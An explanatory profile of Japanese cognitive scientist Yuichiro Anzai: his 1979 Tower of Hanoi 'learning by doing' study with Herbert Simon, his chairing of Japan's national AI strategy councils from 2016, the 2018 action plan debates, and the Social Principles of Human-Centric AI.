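# Yuichiro Anzai and Japan's national AI strategy councils

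## Who is Yuichiro Anzai, and how did his research shape his view of AI?

Yuichiro Anzai (安西祐一郎) is a Japanese cognitive scientist and university administrator. He became known for research on how people learn to solve problems, and later ran Keio University in Tokyo and then the government's main agency for funding academic research. From 2016 he chaired the council that wrote Japan's first national AI strategy, and then chaired its successor in the Cabinet Office. In *人工知能・認知科学・データサイエンスの相互関係* ("The Interrelation of AI, Cognitive Science and Data Science"), a lecture to data scientists in Tokyo, Anzai (2017) defined cognitive science as the science of understanding the workings of the mind through the concept of "information" (translated from the Japanese).

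Anzai took his doctorate at Keio University in 1974, then went to Carnegie Mellon University as a postdoctoral fellow in psychology and computer science (1976–78) and returned as a visiting assistant professor (1981–82). Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the earliest AI programs and treated them as theories of human thought, worked there. Anzai taught social psychology and cognitive science at Hokkaido University from 1985 to 1988, then returned to Keio as professor of information and computer science. He stayed until 2011, serving as dean of science and technology (1993–2001) and as president (2001–09). From 2011 to 2018 he was president of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a funding agency. In 2015 he became a Person of Cultural Merit, a national honour, for his work in cognitive science and for combining it with information science.

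Anzai's latest post on record is at a think tank, the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research. Its undated profile, *Yuichiro Anzai*, from 2018 or later, lists him as executive director and chief executive, with advisory posts at Keio and the funding agency. It is unclear which of these posts he still holds. The profile credits him with nearly 400 reviewed articles and books but names none of them. In 2017, Anzai listed an English-language book, *Learning and Interaction: Models of Cognitive Processes*, as in press.

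### Learning by doing

Anzai's best-known paper followed his first stay in Pittsburgh. In *The theory of learning by doing*, published in *Psychological Review*, Anzai and Simon (1979) set out to explain how a person can get better at a task when nobody teaches or corrects them. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver has to move a stack of disks, largest at the bottom, from peg A to peg C, using peg B as a spare. The solver may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Simon had already classified the possible strategies in 1975, according to Goldwater's lecture notes, *Cognitive Modeling*. He and Anzai now wanted to explain how someone gets from a poor strategy to a good one.

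The evidence came from one woman, who talked aloud while working on the five-disk puzzle for about 90 minutes. VanLehn (1989) later analyzed the transcript line by line in *Rule Acquisition Events in the Discovery of Problem Solving Strategies*. On her first attempt, she moved the smallest disk to B, gave up after 11 moves, and correctly blamed that opening move. On her second, she used the other opening move and succeeded. She then set herself the one-, two-, three- and four-disk versions before solving the five-disk puzzle again, and solved it once more when the experimenter asked. All three of her complete solutions took the minimum of 31 moves, so her improvement after the first attempt shows only in what she said.

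Anzai and Simon found four strategies in her talk. She began with selective search. She looked only at disks that were free to move and followed two rules of thumb, never to move the same disk twice in a row and never to return the smallest disk to the peg it had just left. During the second attempt she began to name more distant targets, such as disk 4 to peg B or disk 5 to peg C, which they called the goal-peg strategy. (VanLehn thinks it mixes selective search with the next strategy.) With disk subgoaling, she picked the largest disk not yet on C, found the largest disk in its way, worked out where that one had to go, and repeated the reasoning until she reached a disk she could move. By the last attempt she was thinking about whole stacks, which Anzai and Simon called pyramid subgoaling. For example, to move the top three disks to C, she would first move the top two to B.

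Their computer model was a production system, a program consisting of if-then rules that act on a small working memory. Unusually, it added rules to itself. It checked its working memory for patterns in its recent moves. If a run of moves had led to a bad position, it wrote a rule to block that run, and if a run had led to a good position, it wrote a rule to bring it about again. It could also combine recurring runs into single units. Without outside feedback, the program went through the same changes of strategy as the woman had, so Anzai and Simon argued that it was a plausible account of how she learned.

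### Three disks in seven moves

The three-disk version is small enough to work through in full, and it shows what separates searching from planning. Disk 1 is the smallest.

| Move | Selective search | Planning by subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disk 1, A to C | A guess: B is equally open | Frees disk 2, which has to leave A before disk 3 can move |
| 2. Disk 2, A to B | The only legal move that does not repeat disk 1 | Frees disk 3 |
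| 3. Disk 1, C to B | Disk 1 came from A, so only B remains | Empties peg C for disk 3 |
| 4. Disk 3, A to C | The only legal move that does not repeat disk 1 | Puts the largest disk in place |
| 5. Disk 1, B to A | Disk 1 came from C, so only A remains | Frees disk 2 |
| 6. Disk 2, B to C | The only legal move that does not repeat disk 1 | Puts the second disk in place |
| 7. Disk 1, A to C | Disk 1 came from B, so only C remains | Finishes the tower |

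Both methods produce the same moves, but the search begins with a guess. If the solver had first moved disk 1 to B, following the same two rules of thumb would have built the whole tower on B, the wrong peg, also in seven moves. The planner works out the first move from the goal. Disk 3 must reach C, so disk 2 must go to B, so disk 1 must go to C. The woman reasoned the same way, saying, "For that, 2 will have to go to B."

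With four disks, the reasoning takes one more step and the correct first move changes from C to B, which she also worked out. Someone who had only memorised the first move for three disks would have got it wrong. Thinking in stacks reveals the general method for *n* disks, which is to move the top *n* − 1 out of the way, move the largest, then move the *n* − 1 back on top of it. If T(*n*) is the number of moves, then T(*n*) = 2T(*n* − 1) + 1 with T(1) = 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1, or 7 moves for three disks, 15 for four and 31 for five.

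### What one learner can show

One adult found a general method without instruction, and a fully specified program can reproduce the order in which her strategies changed. A single transcript can establish that both are possible, but I wouldn't put much weight on either claim beyond that, and the later literature gives several reasons for caution.

VanLehn notes that by 1989 three other models had reproduced some or all of the same changes as the program, by very different means. One analysed trees of possible moves, one was a neural network, and one stored the results of its own problem solving as new rules. The order of the strategies is not enough to show which model is right. Ruiz and Newell, who built the last of these models, pointed out that earlier accounts assume means-ends analysis, the habit of working back from a goal to whatever blocks it. If the woman already had that habit,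 she adapted a known method to a new puzzle, which is a smaller achievement than inventing one.

The strategies also don't fully match what she said. VanLehn found that nearly all her extra talk fell on moves 1, 5, 9 and every fourth move after that, in all three complete solutions. Selective search predicts that she would not struggle this way on the second attempt, and the subgoal strategies predict that she would name more goals than she did. He proposes that a few simple, unchanging rules produced 95 of her 130 moves, and that she learned during 11 short episodes among the remaining moves. She was stuck in eight of those episodes. His model accounts for 96% of her moves and stated goals, by a measure he admits is ad hoc.

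VanLehn also disagreed about her motive. Anzai and Simon thought she wanted a more efficient solution, but he thought she wanted to understand one she already had. When she reached three disks, she seems to have deliberately set aside rules that would have solved the puzzle at once. Her first version of the subgoal rule covered only disks 1 and 2, and she generalized it one detail at a time as it failed in new positions. Even then she sometimes lapsed into the old rules. She was probably not a typical subject, since VanLehn counts her among the best solvers in the literature.

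The paper remained well regarded despite these objections. Neth and Payne (2002), in *Thinking by Doing*, called it a major breakthrough, although their own work on the puzzle found strong evidence that people make moves in order to plan and no evidence that they make moves in order to learn. Anzai went on to study other learners, including schoolchildren in *Learning Recursive Procedures By Middleschool Children* (Anzai and Uesato, 1982). In the acknowledgements to a late edition of his best-known book, *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) listed Anzai among the colleagues whose ideas were most relevant to the edition's new themes.

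### From puzzles to interaction

The woman in the 1979 study worked on a puzzle that did not respond to her, whereas Anzai's later research concerned interaction with people, computers and robots that do. His slides for a May 2017 talk in Osaka, *人工知能の未来戦略* ("Future Strategy for Artificial Intelligence"; Anzai, 2017), include a 1986 project at Hokkaido on human-computer interaction in natural language, which he followed with work on robots. Some of the robot material in his lectures, including a public trial in a shopping centre in summer 2007, came from Norihiro Hagita of the research institute ATR, so it is better evidence of Anzai's interests than of his own experiments.

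Anzai viewed human-robot interaction as a broad field. In a diagram in the Tokyo lecture, he placed some twenty topics around it. Artificial intelligence was one of them, along with perception and memory, emotion, language, body movement, sensors and computer architecture.

The Osaka slides turn this into a research programme with four questions. What governs how information is processed when people interact with other people or with things? What does it mean to "share information"? What internal mechanisms does an agent need to take part? What information does an agent acquire about itself, its partner and third parties, and how does it acquire that information and infer that it is shared?

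The last question hints at an answer to the second. If an agent has to *infer* that information is shared, then sharing requires more than two agents holding the same data. Suppose a person points at a cup and a robot turns its camera towards it. Both now have information about the cup, but the person will act differently depending on whether she thinks the robot has noticed what she meant. A diagram in the Tokyo lecture seems to express this formally. Each agent A has a state of information at time *t*, written I_A(*t*), and further terms such as I_AB(*t*) and I_AA(*t*), which probably stand for A's information about B and about itself. The slides do not define these symbols, so this reading is an interpretation, as is the cup example. Anzai set out the full theory in a 2017 article in the Japanese journal *Cognitive Studies*.

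He used the abbreviation GRAMES for the mechanisms inside each agent: goal-directed mechanisms, reward systems, attention systems, motivational mechanisms, mechanisms for emotion, and social information processing. The 1979 model had goals and a working memory, and its learning depended on telling good positions from bad, but it had no emotions and no partner. In the slides, he listed the six GRAMES components but did not specify how they would work together in a program.

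### The link to his view of AI

Anzai himself drew one connection between his research and AI. Speaking in Osaka as chair of the AI strategy council, he presented the questions about shared information under the heading "The future of AI research" (translated), as his example of where the field should go. The Tokyo lecture supports the same reading, because he defined AI there as the science and technology of realising human intellectual functions by machine, which makes the human mind the standard for AI to match. He also quoted a remark he attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky: "Full automatic is easy. Including a human makes it much more difficult."

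Anzai listed what the current AI boom had in common with earlier ones, starting with the tendency to underestimate human intelligence. The list also included his complaint about people who suddenly hold forth on human superiority or the threat to humanity, so he was not simply siding with people against machines. He acknowledged that the limits of machine learning were not yet in sight.

In the same lecture, Anzai connected interaction to the national policy of Society 5.0, the Japanese government's name for a society that joins digital and physical systems to serve both economic growth and social needs. On his final slide, about how technologies change societies over roughly half a century, he described the path to Society 5.0 as a union of interaction technology with a new "communication society" (translated).

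Neither set of slides cites the 1979 paper, so any link between the Tower of Hanoi research and these views is an inference. The research problems Anzai listed in 2017 included learning from small amounts of data, transferring what a system has learned to a different domain, and explaining the learning process in causal terms. Similarly, the woman in Pittsburgh had learned from a handful of puzzles and applied a rule from three disks to five. But many machine-learning researchers wanted the same things in 2017, including some who had not worked with Simon.

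Other parts of the lecture drew little on the study of the mind. Anzai described AI technology, in his own English, as "a technology for giving nearly correct solutions to NP-complete problems", meaning problems whose answers are easy to check but for which no known method stays fast as the problems grow. He attributed the AI boom to better hardware, software, networks, algorithms and data, and to the strategies of the companies that owned them, but did not list cognitive science as a cause.

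## What did the AI strategy councils do under Anzai, and what did he think of the results?

On 12 April 2016 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe told a meeting of ministers and business leaders that Japan would have research goals for AI, and a roadmap for bringing it into industry, by March 2017. He would create the Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council (人工知能技術戦略会議), or the 2016 council, to write them. He wanted it to be free of *tatewari*, Japanese ministries' habit of running their programmes separately. Anzai became its chair, and the council met the deadline. It had much less success against *tatewari*, and some of the best evidence for that comes from Anzai himself.

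### A council of institutions

Anzai's May 2017 slides list nine founding members besides himself. Two came from Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, two were the presidents of the universities of Tokyo and Osaka, and five ran national research or funding agencies. The adviser was Kazuo Kyuma, a full-time member of the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), which sets Japan's overall science policy. Bureau chiefs from three ministries also took part.

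The communications ministry's research institute, NICT, worked on speech translation and on reading information from the brain. The education and science ministry (MEXT) had RIKEN for basic research and training, and the economy ministry had AIST for applied research and standards. The council did not create the AI centres at AIST and RIKEN. According to *AI R&D in Japan*, a MEXT white paper chapter, AIST opened its centre in May 2015 and RIKEN opened its own in April 2016, the month of Abe's announcement. The council's job was to make existing institutions share goals and stop duplicating each other's work.

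In December 2017 the health, agriculture and transport ministries joined the council, along with the Cabinet Office. The three original ministries did research, whereas the new ones oversaw the hospitals, farms and roads where people would use that research. By June 2018 the council had 13 members under Anzai, ten of whom ran national institutes or funding agencies. Most members therefore led the programmes they were supposed to coordinate, which probably made it hard for the council to cut any programme.

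### The March 2017 strategy

The council chose three priority fields in its strategy: productivity, health and care, and mobility. The industrialisation roadmap described three phases for each field, running to about 2030.

| Field | Where the roadmap started | Where it was meant to end |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Smart factories, and AI that helps companies develop products | No barriers between industries, and no waste |
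| Health, medical care and nursing | AI that assists doctors, and sensors in nursing homes | Sensors on everyone, with preventive care as part of daily life |
| Mobility | AI that recognises obstacles and warns drivers of danger | No deaths from human error, and travel time free for other uses |

According to a note on the roadmap, its dates showed only when each step would become technically possible, and laws and institutions could change the outcome. To reach those steps, the strategy set out five lines of policy: research and development, training, shared data and software tools, support for start-ups, and public understanding of AI. Cabinet Office slides from February 2018 describe an approach that built on Japan's strength in the skill and data found in workplaces such as factories and hospitals, and was supposed to attract private investment.

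Anzai gave blunter advice in Osaka two months after the strategy came out. He told his audience to identify usable technology quickly and put it to work at once, while aiming beyond what would soon become a commodity. He wanted whole solutions as well as component technologies, talent from anywhere in the world, and a chief digital officer in each organisation responsible for data, AI and security. He said researchers should look for the basic problems that a "knowledge-based social infrastructure" (translated) would need solved, rather than fashionable topics.

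He also borrowed the business scholar Michael Porter's definition of strategy as positioning, trade-offs and fit. By this definition, a strategy requires deciding what to give up and making the remaining parts reinforce each other, so a list of worthwhile projects isn't enough. Anzai did not apply this test to his own council's work in the slides, but within a year he and others were criticizing that work on much the same grounds.

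### February 2018: "still" divided

On 1 February 2018 Kyuma chaired a CSTI discussion of AI strategy. According to the minutes, Hiroto Izumi, a special adviser to the prime minister, opened it by saying Anzai had just told him that the ministries still seemed divided and that, if the government was serious, it had to commit fully. Anzai then spoke somewhat more diplomatically, saying that setting up a council achieved nothing on its own and that the people in the room had to talk to each other and work in one direction. Kyuma agreed that each ministry was optimising only its own part.

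Anzai asked the government to back start-ups and connect them with established companies, since he thought new industries would come from such combinations. He asked for freer movement of workers, with more flexible hiring and pay, starting in AI and IT. He also wanted a measure of how much AI contributed to productivity. He said that AI is used in so many fields that its effect is hard to see, and that the public needed figures.

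Toru Nishikawa, president of the Tokyo start-up Preferred Networks, was present and offered a good example of the first request. He said that working with Toyota and the robot maker Fanuc had greatly sped up his business. He thought Japan still had a chance, especially where software meets hardware. He also proposed that the government commit to a schedule of minimum-wage rises to give companies a reason to automate. Keidanren's representative was gloomier and described Japanese companies as a lap behind the world in AI research and development.

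Junichi Tsujii, who led AIST's AI centre, doubted the emphasis on productivity. He argued that making existing companies more efficient was too indirect a benefit to attract investment by itself, and that Japan needed new kinds of business that made large profits. He also worried that the push for practical use was pulling researchers away from the core technology. His argument about productivity would be a fair objection to Anzai's third request if productivity were the only goal, but Anzai had also asked for new industries.

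Izumi closed by saying that everyone knew what needed doing and that the government had failed to do it in time. He called for an action plan with a schedule.

### June 2018: the action plan

Takao Nitta, a Cabinet Office official, presented the plan to the 2016 council on 26 June 2018. He explained that it matched each part of the strategy with projects from the six ministries and the Cabinet Office, and gave each a goal, a date and a responsible body. One goal was to create by 2022 at least 20 practical cases in which AI and related technology raised productivity by 10% or more.

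Its basic research priorities included AI that interacts well with people, learns from small amounts of data and can explain its conclusions. All three resemble research problems Anzai had listed in 2017. The resemblance doesn't show that he added them, since officials had pointed in February to the Obama administration's 2016 research plan, which also prioritized collaboration between people and AI.

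Kenichiro Yamanishi, Keidanren's representative, said the plan merely collected what each ministry was already doing. Kyuma, who by then ran the national agricultural research organisation, said the council still lacked a way to divide the work and check progress. Hiroaki Ishizuka, head of the funding agency NEDO, said the plan covered data gathering in fine words, and he wanted milestones for it.

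Anzai agreed with most of this but was impatient with it. He said it was "no longer the time for discussion" (translated) because the cooperation everyone was asking for should already exist. In his view, the debate kept repeating itself, and the council needed to separate the legal and institutional problems that only the state could solve from the work that companies would do better.

Anzai favoured building new data sets. Early proposals had assumed that organisations could simply pool the data they had, but he thought this almost impossible because data is valuable and its owners won't give it away. He had already objected in February when Toshio Yanagida, head of NICT's brain research centre, seemed to think Anzai wanted all data opened up. Tsujii supported Anzai, arguing that people collect useful data when they have a particular task in mind and expect to earn something from it. Yanagida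 added that the data hospitals already held was nearly useless for AI analysis.

Anzai's deeper objection was that the plan looked to him like a continuation of past policy, while he saw AI as a trigger for changing the structure of Japanese industry. He said he had long pressed officials for a large-scale effort on start-ups, but that Japan's employment system made it hard to put one together. At the end he admitted, "I honestly can't shake off a sense of unease" (translated), and accepted that the council shared the blame.

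Nitta defended the plan as a "living document", using the English phrase. He said the council had just grown from three ministries to six, other countries were moving quickly, and officials needed a common text for tracking each project, which they would revise as they went. He acknowledged that nobody had yet checked whether the listed projects would be enough to meet the goals, and that the start-up measures were unfinished.

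This is a reasonable way to begin in a field that changes so fast, but someone must have the power to stop what isn't working. Izumi doubted that anyone did. Officials said in their slides that the government would expand effective projects and merge or close weak ones, and he suspected they had not thought about how. He cited Japan's medical research agency, created to bring several ministries' budgets together. Even there, he said, the cooperation shown by arrows on the charts was not really happening, so he saw little hope for an ad hoc council.

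Izumi then told Anzai, the chair, "I don't think you believe Japan can win with this plan" (translated), and invited him to come and say what the government should do instead. Anzai thanked him for his "very powerful words" (translated) and closed the meeting without confirming or denying the claim. The judgement that Japan would lose is therefore Izumi's reading of Anzai, though Anzai's own recorded words do express unease. He had nevertheless asked the members to approve the plan for the time being, subject to later changes, and they did.

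### The Execution Council and its strategies

By September 2018 the government had replaced the 2016 council with the AI Strategy Execution Council (AI戦略実行会議), which it presented as a stronger version. The new council was much smaller, with Anzai as chair and two other members, Hiroaki Kitano, president of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, and Atsushi Shinjo, a Keio professor. They reported to a council of ministers under the chief cabinet secretary, Yoshihide Suga. This arrangement came close to what Izumi had described in June, when he said coordination needed a senior politician in charge.

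On 28 September, Anzai told the ministers that Japan was behind in every respect, with too few skilled people, timid investment and divided ministries, and that it was starting to trail Europe and Singapore as well as the United States and China. Kitano said that he and his colleagues had interviewed officials and been surprised to find no policy design based on the whole picture. He also warned against planning everything, since deep learning had come from researchers working outside any priority area.

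On 29 March 2019 Anzai presented the experts' proposal for AI Strategy 2019, and the ministers adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI at the same meeting. The proposal's four goals covered talent, industrial competitiveness, technology and international cooperation, and its education targets were the most ambitious part. Anzai stressed that the proposal was not a collection of ministries' measures, which is what Yamanishi had accused the 2018 plan of being. The government adopted its own version that June.

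The Japan Association of New Economy (2020), a business group of mainly internet companies, argued in *AI実装に向けた政策提言* ("Policy Proposals for Implementing AI") that the strategy had high ideals but too little that would change how companies invested or individuals behaved. It suggested setting a target for the size of the AI industry, perhaps 100 trillion yen.

Anzai could also influence projects more directly as head of the AI section of PRISM, a Cabinet Office programme that added money to ministries' existing research. A 2021 Cabinet Office brochure, *AI戦略の推進により、日本が抱える課題解決の加速を目指す* ("Speeding Up Solutions to Japan's Problems by Advancing the AI Strategy"), describes six projects. In one, the communications ministry and the police agency worked together to install 5G base stations on traffic lights. A first-person text beside Anzai's profile describes Japan's competitiveness in AI as insufficient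 and includes a request that every project plan how to continue after public funding ends. The text is unsigned, so it is weaker evidence of his views than the minutes are.

Ministers adopted AI Strategy 2021 on 11 June 2021. That September, the Execution Council approved a study group to prepare the next strategy. The council's three members decided this by circulating papers instead of meeting (Cabinet Office, 2021). The drafting thus passed to a group chaired by Kitano. Anzai still chaired the parent council, but the group's membership list does not include him.

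AI Strategy 2022 followed in April. It set out concrete measures for a fifth goal, protection against pandemics and large disasters, which the government had added in June 2021. The Cabinet Office's outline for ministers (2022) also singled out deep learning for images and language as an important field for companies, seven months before ChatGPT appeared.

### What became of the targets

*ＡＩ戦略 2022（素案）*, the Cabinet Office's first draft of AI Strategy 2022, opens by reviewing earlier work in general terms, without giving a count of the 20 productivity cases. It credits the 2019 strategy with bringing AI and data science into schools and company training, but concedes that people could not yet fully feel the effects in talent, competitiveness or research. The review doesn't show whether Japan reached 20 cases, or whether anyone kept counting after the Execution Council took over.

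The same draft calls the 2019 strategy Japan's first, although there was already one in 2017. The April 2022 version dropped the claim, and MEXT's history of the strategies starts in 2017.

Goals that required officials to produce a document or set up an organisation did better. In June 2018 officials promised the Social Principles by the end of the fiscal year, and ministers adopted them two days before that deadline. The 2019 proposal called for a research network around the three AI centres, and the centres launched one that December. Neither result shows much about whether factories or hospitals worked any better.

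Anzai had asked for a measure that would show the public what AI was already contributing, and it is also hard to say he got one. The figures in a July 2026 Cabinet Office lecture are only estimates of what adoption would bring. According to these, robots, self-driving vehicles and AI would raise labour productivity by an average of 1.3% a year and cut working time by 17.2%, equal to about 12 million workers.

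### The 2023 change and the end of Anzai's role

ChatGPT led the government to change its AI strategy and its advisers. In March 2023, a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (2023) declared a new era of AI in a draft white paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー* ("AI White Paper"), and called for a new national strategy. By May the government had set up the AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議) under Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo. Its eight members included Kitano but not Anzai.

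The new council did not formally replace Anzai's. An undated government chart of the new arrangements shows both, with Anzai still chairing the Execution Council. But Matsuo's council produced the government's review of AI issues in May 2023 and the interim report of February 2025 that led to the AI Act. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba attended its meeting on 2 June 2025, just after parliament passed the law, according to the Cabinet Office's summary (2025).

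The Act deals with the problem Abe had named in 2016. The science minister's July 2025 slides list stronger central coordination first among the policies behind it, followed by a national plan (the AI Basic Plan), official guidelines, and government investigations with advice to companies. The Act created an AI Strategy Headquarters led by the prime minister. In September 2025 the headquarters set up a council of senior officials from across the government, and Matsuo later chaired a separate panel of outside experts.

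| Body | Chair | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 council | Anzai | 2017 strategy and roadmap, 2018 action plan |
| Execution Council, from 2018 | Anzai | Experts' proposal for AI Strategy 2019; oversight of later strategies |
| Study group, from 2021 | Kitano | Preparation of AI Strategy 2022 |
| AI Strategy Council, from 2023 | Matsuo | Response to generative AI, groundwork for the AI Act |
| Expert panel, from 2025 | Matsuo | Advice under the AI Act |

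None of these documents gives a date or reason for Anzai's departure. The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research (2020) listed him as chair of the Execution Council in December 2020, as did the circulated decision of September 2021 and the chart drawn up for the 2023 change. He is not on the new expert panel's attendance lists for November 2025 or April 2026. No resignation or dismissal is on record, so the most likely explanation is that his role lapsed as the work moved to Matsuo's council. His influence on strategy had probably shrunk earlier, when Kitano's group took over the drafting in 2021.

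## What is human-centric AI, and how much of it is Anzai's work?

"Human-centric AI" is the Japanese government's name for AI that expands what people can do and leaves them to decide how to use it. The main statement of the idea is the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which ministers adopted in March 2019. Anzai chaired the councils that oversaw the drafting, but he was not one of the drafters and said little about ethics in the meetings where he could have raised it.

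### What the principles say

The official English text of the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* does not strictly define AI and applies its principles to "highly complex information systems in general". It begins with three values. Dignity means that people use AI as a tool without depending on it too much, and that nobody uses it to control human behaviour for efficiency. Diversity and inclusion means that people of different backgrounds can pursue their own well-being. Sustainability covers creating new businesses, reducing social disparities and addressing environmental problems such as climate change.

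Seven principles follow from these values.

| Principle | Main demands |
|---|---|
| Human-centric | AI must not infringe basic rights; people decide how to use it, and those who develop, supply or use it answer for the results |
| Education and literacy | Everyone can learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science |
| Privacy | People have a real say in the handling of their data, and sensitive data gets more protection |
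| Security | Society weighs AI's benefits against its new risks and does not rely on only a few kinds of AI |
| Fair competition | No country or company uses a dominant position to collect data unfairly |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | No unjustified discrimination, and suitable explanations of when and how an organisation uses AI |
| Innovation | Researchers and data move across borders and sectors, and the government removes regulatory obstacles |

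The drafters wanted an AI-ready society, which they defined as "a society adapted to the use of AI". This meant changes in people's abilities, social systems such as health care and transport, industry, the conditions for innovation, and governance. Companies, for example, would base their strategies on using AI, and organisations would store information in a form that AI could analyse. Wright (2023) objects in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* that this makes society adapt to the technology when it should be the other way round. The definition invites that reading, but the drafters also wrote that humans still had to answer the question "What are we using AI for?"

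The principles carry no penalties and are mainly for lawmakers and ministries. The drafters left developers and companies to adopt their own, more detailed principles. The phrase "non-regulatory, non-binding" appears only in the passage about sharing those detailed principles with other countries. The headline of an early 2019 news item from the Science & Technology Office Tokyo, *Japan to hold companies accountable for AI decisions*, was therefore stronger than the text could support.

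Hiring, which that item mentioned as one use of AI that worried people, shows how two of the principles would work. Suppose a developer trains software to rank job applicants, using data on a company's past hires, most of whom were men. The software recommends 30 of every 100 men but only 15 of every 100 equally qualified women. (These figures are invented.) The drafters attributed this kind of bias to social conditions and distinguished it from statistical bias and bias that malicious users introduce. Under the fairness principle, the developer would have to correct it. The company would have to tell applicants that it used AI, where the data came from and how it had checked the results.

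The privacy principle would limit what else the software could do. The drafters warned that AI can estimate someone's politics or finances very accurately from data about their behaviour, so software that scanned social media could infer things that applicants would never put on a form.

But the two principles can also conflict. The developer can't discover the gap between 30 and 15 without knowing which applicants are women. To test for discrimination by religion or political belief, it would need some of the data that the privacy principle protects most. The drafters asked for balance and for explanations suited to each case. They didn't say how large a gap is acceptable or who should decide, so a ministry or company would still have to write those rules.

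### Who wrote them

Japan's work on AI ethics began with a controversy in 2014, when, as Wright recounts, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence put a picture of a humanoid maid holding a broom on the cover of its journal and many people condemned it as sexist. The society set up an ethics committee, whose 2017 guidelines did not mention sexism but required AI itself to follow them if it was to become "a member or a quasi-member of society".

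Officials told the council drafting the Social Principles to consult three Japanese sources: those guidelines, the communications ministry's 2017 draft guidelines for AI developers, and a set of principles that Keidanren was still writing. The drafting council's rules, dated 25 April 2018, placed it under the 2016 council and defined its purpose as producing principles that Japan could take to the G7 and the OECD.

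Osamu Sudo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the drafting council, and Hiroaki Kitano was vice-chair. The official list has 25 names, including people from Toyota, Hitachi and the Japan Medical Association, the head of a study group on technology for older people, and Yutaka Matsuo, who later chaired the AI Strategy Council. Anzai is not on the list, and he was not among the members at the meeting of 28 February 2019. *Analyzing the Discussion Process* (Maruyama, 2023) reports that the group held eight sessions in 2018. The government re-established the group under the Execution Council in February 2019, so Anzai was one level above the drafters throughout.

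The communications ministry had a much more direct influence. Sudo also chaired its council on AI, as his slides for *AI-Readyのために* ("Towards AI-Readiness"; Sudo, 2021) show. Its vice-chair, the law professor Susumu Hirano, was another of the drafters. Wright says the Social Principles essentially merged the ministry's two sets of guidelines. This is a little too strong, because education, fair competition and innovation have no counterpart among the principles he lists from either set, though most of the rest do.

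Wright interviewed three members of the committees that wrote Japan's AI principles. One said the ministry had coined the term "AI network society" to claim AI for itself, since networks were its responsibility. Two other ministries also wanted control of AI. Abe had created the 2016 council to end this rivalry.

The drafters also considered a principle against military AI, based on the article of Japan's constitution that renounces war. An interviewee told Wright that most members hesitated to put something so political in an official document. They dropped the principle to keep the text acceptable abroad, particularly to the United States and China.

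### Anzai's part

Anzai's 2016 council, which had agreed to create the drafting group, heard a progress report from Takao Nitta on 26 June 2018. He described a lively debate. Some drafters worried that foreign companies would siphon off Japanese data. Others warned that nobody would listen if Japan pushed its own interests too hard, or that fine principles would be pointless if Japanese industry was losing. The group was also asking whether Society 5.0 should favour efficiency and big cities or regional life and a slower pace.

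The minutes record no questions. Anzai asked for comments, thanked Nitta and went on to the action plan, which took up the rest of the meeting.

Several members came back to the subject later. Shojiro Nishio, president of Osaka University, expected the drafters to discuss transparency but warned that pursuing it too far would make AI perform worse. Junichi Tsujii disagreed, because he thought engineers could leave a deep-learning model as it was and explain only the main factors behind a decision, which might be enough for a doctor to trust it. Hiroshi Matsumoto, president of RIKEN, found the report encouraging and wanted philosophers and sociologists involved.

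Anzai spoke briefly. He suggested that "trustworthy" AI meant explainable AI and agreed it was important, but listed it among the topics the council should no longer be discussing. He did not take a side on Nishio's trade-off. Public understanding of AI was on the agenda for the last part of the meeting, but no one had addressed it when he closed the discussion.

The February 2018 policy meeting had been similar. Officials proposed a non-binding government text based on the communications ministry's guidelines, and Keidanren's representative said international discussions leaned too far towards Western values such as human rights and needed Asian ones for balance. Anzai made three requests, about start-ups, job mobility and productivity. Kazuo Kyuma, who chaired the meeting, said at the end that there had been no time to discuss ethics.

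Two meetings about industrial policy are a narrow sample of Anzai's views. In an October 2016 keynote, *AI, ビッグデータ, IoTの研究開発とSociety5.0の実現* ("Research and Development in AI, Big Data and the Internet of Things, and the Realisation of Society 5.0"; Anzai, 2016), he presented Society 5.0 as the question of how Japan could create a society "where individuals thrive and which makes the most of them" (translated) while staying rooted in its history and culture. He listed this among the country's urgent problems, along with economic growth and education.

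The keynote slides also include an English text that Anzai had written for a panel at Carnegie Mellon. He argued there that a society based on big data gave people the chance to think seriously about ethics, security and privacy, and to build them in "to keep human values and the world's sustainable growth". Below it he summed up the problem of governance as "Technology fast, Business fast, Science modest, Policy slow?" Elsewhere in the keynote he proposed rapid deregulation of investment, employment, data sharing and other areas, so he seems to have wanted policy to catch up mainly by loosening regulation.

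The Social Principles overlap somewhat with Anzai's ideas, as they also express the hope that AI will help people use their abilities more fully. But the government had already described Society 5.0 as "human-centered" in its science plan for 2016–2021, and the communications ministry used similar language in 2017. The overlap is too general to show that the Social Principles drew on Anzai's work.

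Anzai returned to ethics at a French-German-Japanese symposium in January 2021. According to Wright, he presented ELSI, the study of technology's ethical, legal and social implications, as a key means of achieving the AI strategy's four goals. Wright criticizes ELSI in Japan for treating ethics as something to add after the engineering is done, to help the public accept the results. Anzai's remark fits that description, although Wright reports it in a single clause and Anzai may have said more.

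Anzai also served on the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, according to the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research. In its 2019 report, the panel recommended that people be able to explain the decisions of autonomous systems and remain accountable for them, and that machines not make life-and-death decisions. These recommendations go further than the Social Principles, but the panel wrote them jointly, so they are weak evidence of Anzai's own position. A search found no statements by Anzai from 2023 to 2026 on generative AI, regulation or catastrophic risk.

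### Did Japan shape the OECD and G20 principles?

All three of Wright's interviewees said that Japan's guidelines had influenced the AI principles the OECD adopted in May 2019. The communications ministry similarly wrote that August that Japan had "led international discussions". The drafters were judging their own work, so it helps to compare the dates and the wording.

The ministry published its first draft principles in April 2016 and a fuller set, explicitly for international discussion, in July 2017, according to Ichikawa's (2025) chronology. The OECD's expert group came later; Sudo's CV, in *CPS/DXの展開とELSIの在り方* ("Cyber-Physical Systems, Digital Transformation and the Role of ELSI"; Sudo, 2022), dates his membership from September 2018 to March 2019. Ministers adopted the Social Principles on 29 March 2019, so the group could have started from the ministry's drafts but not from the finished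 Japanese text.

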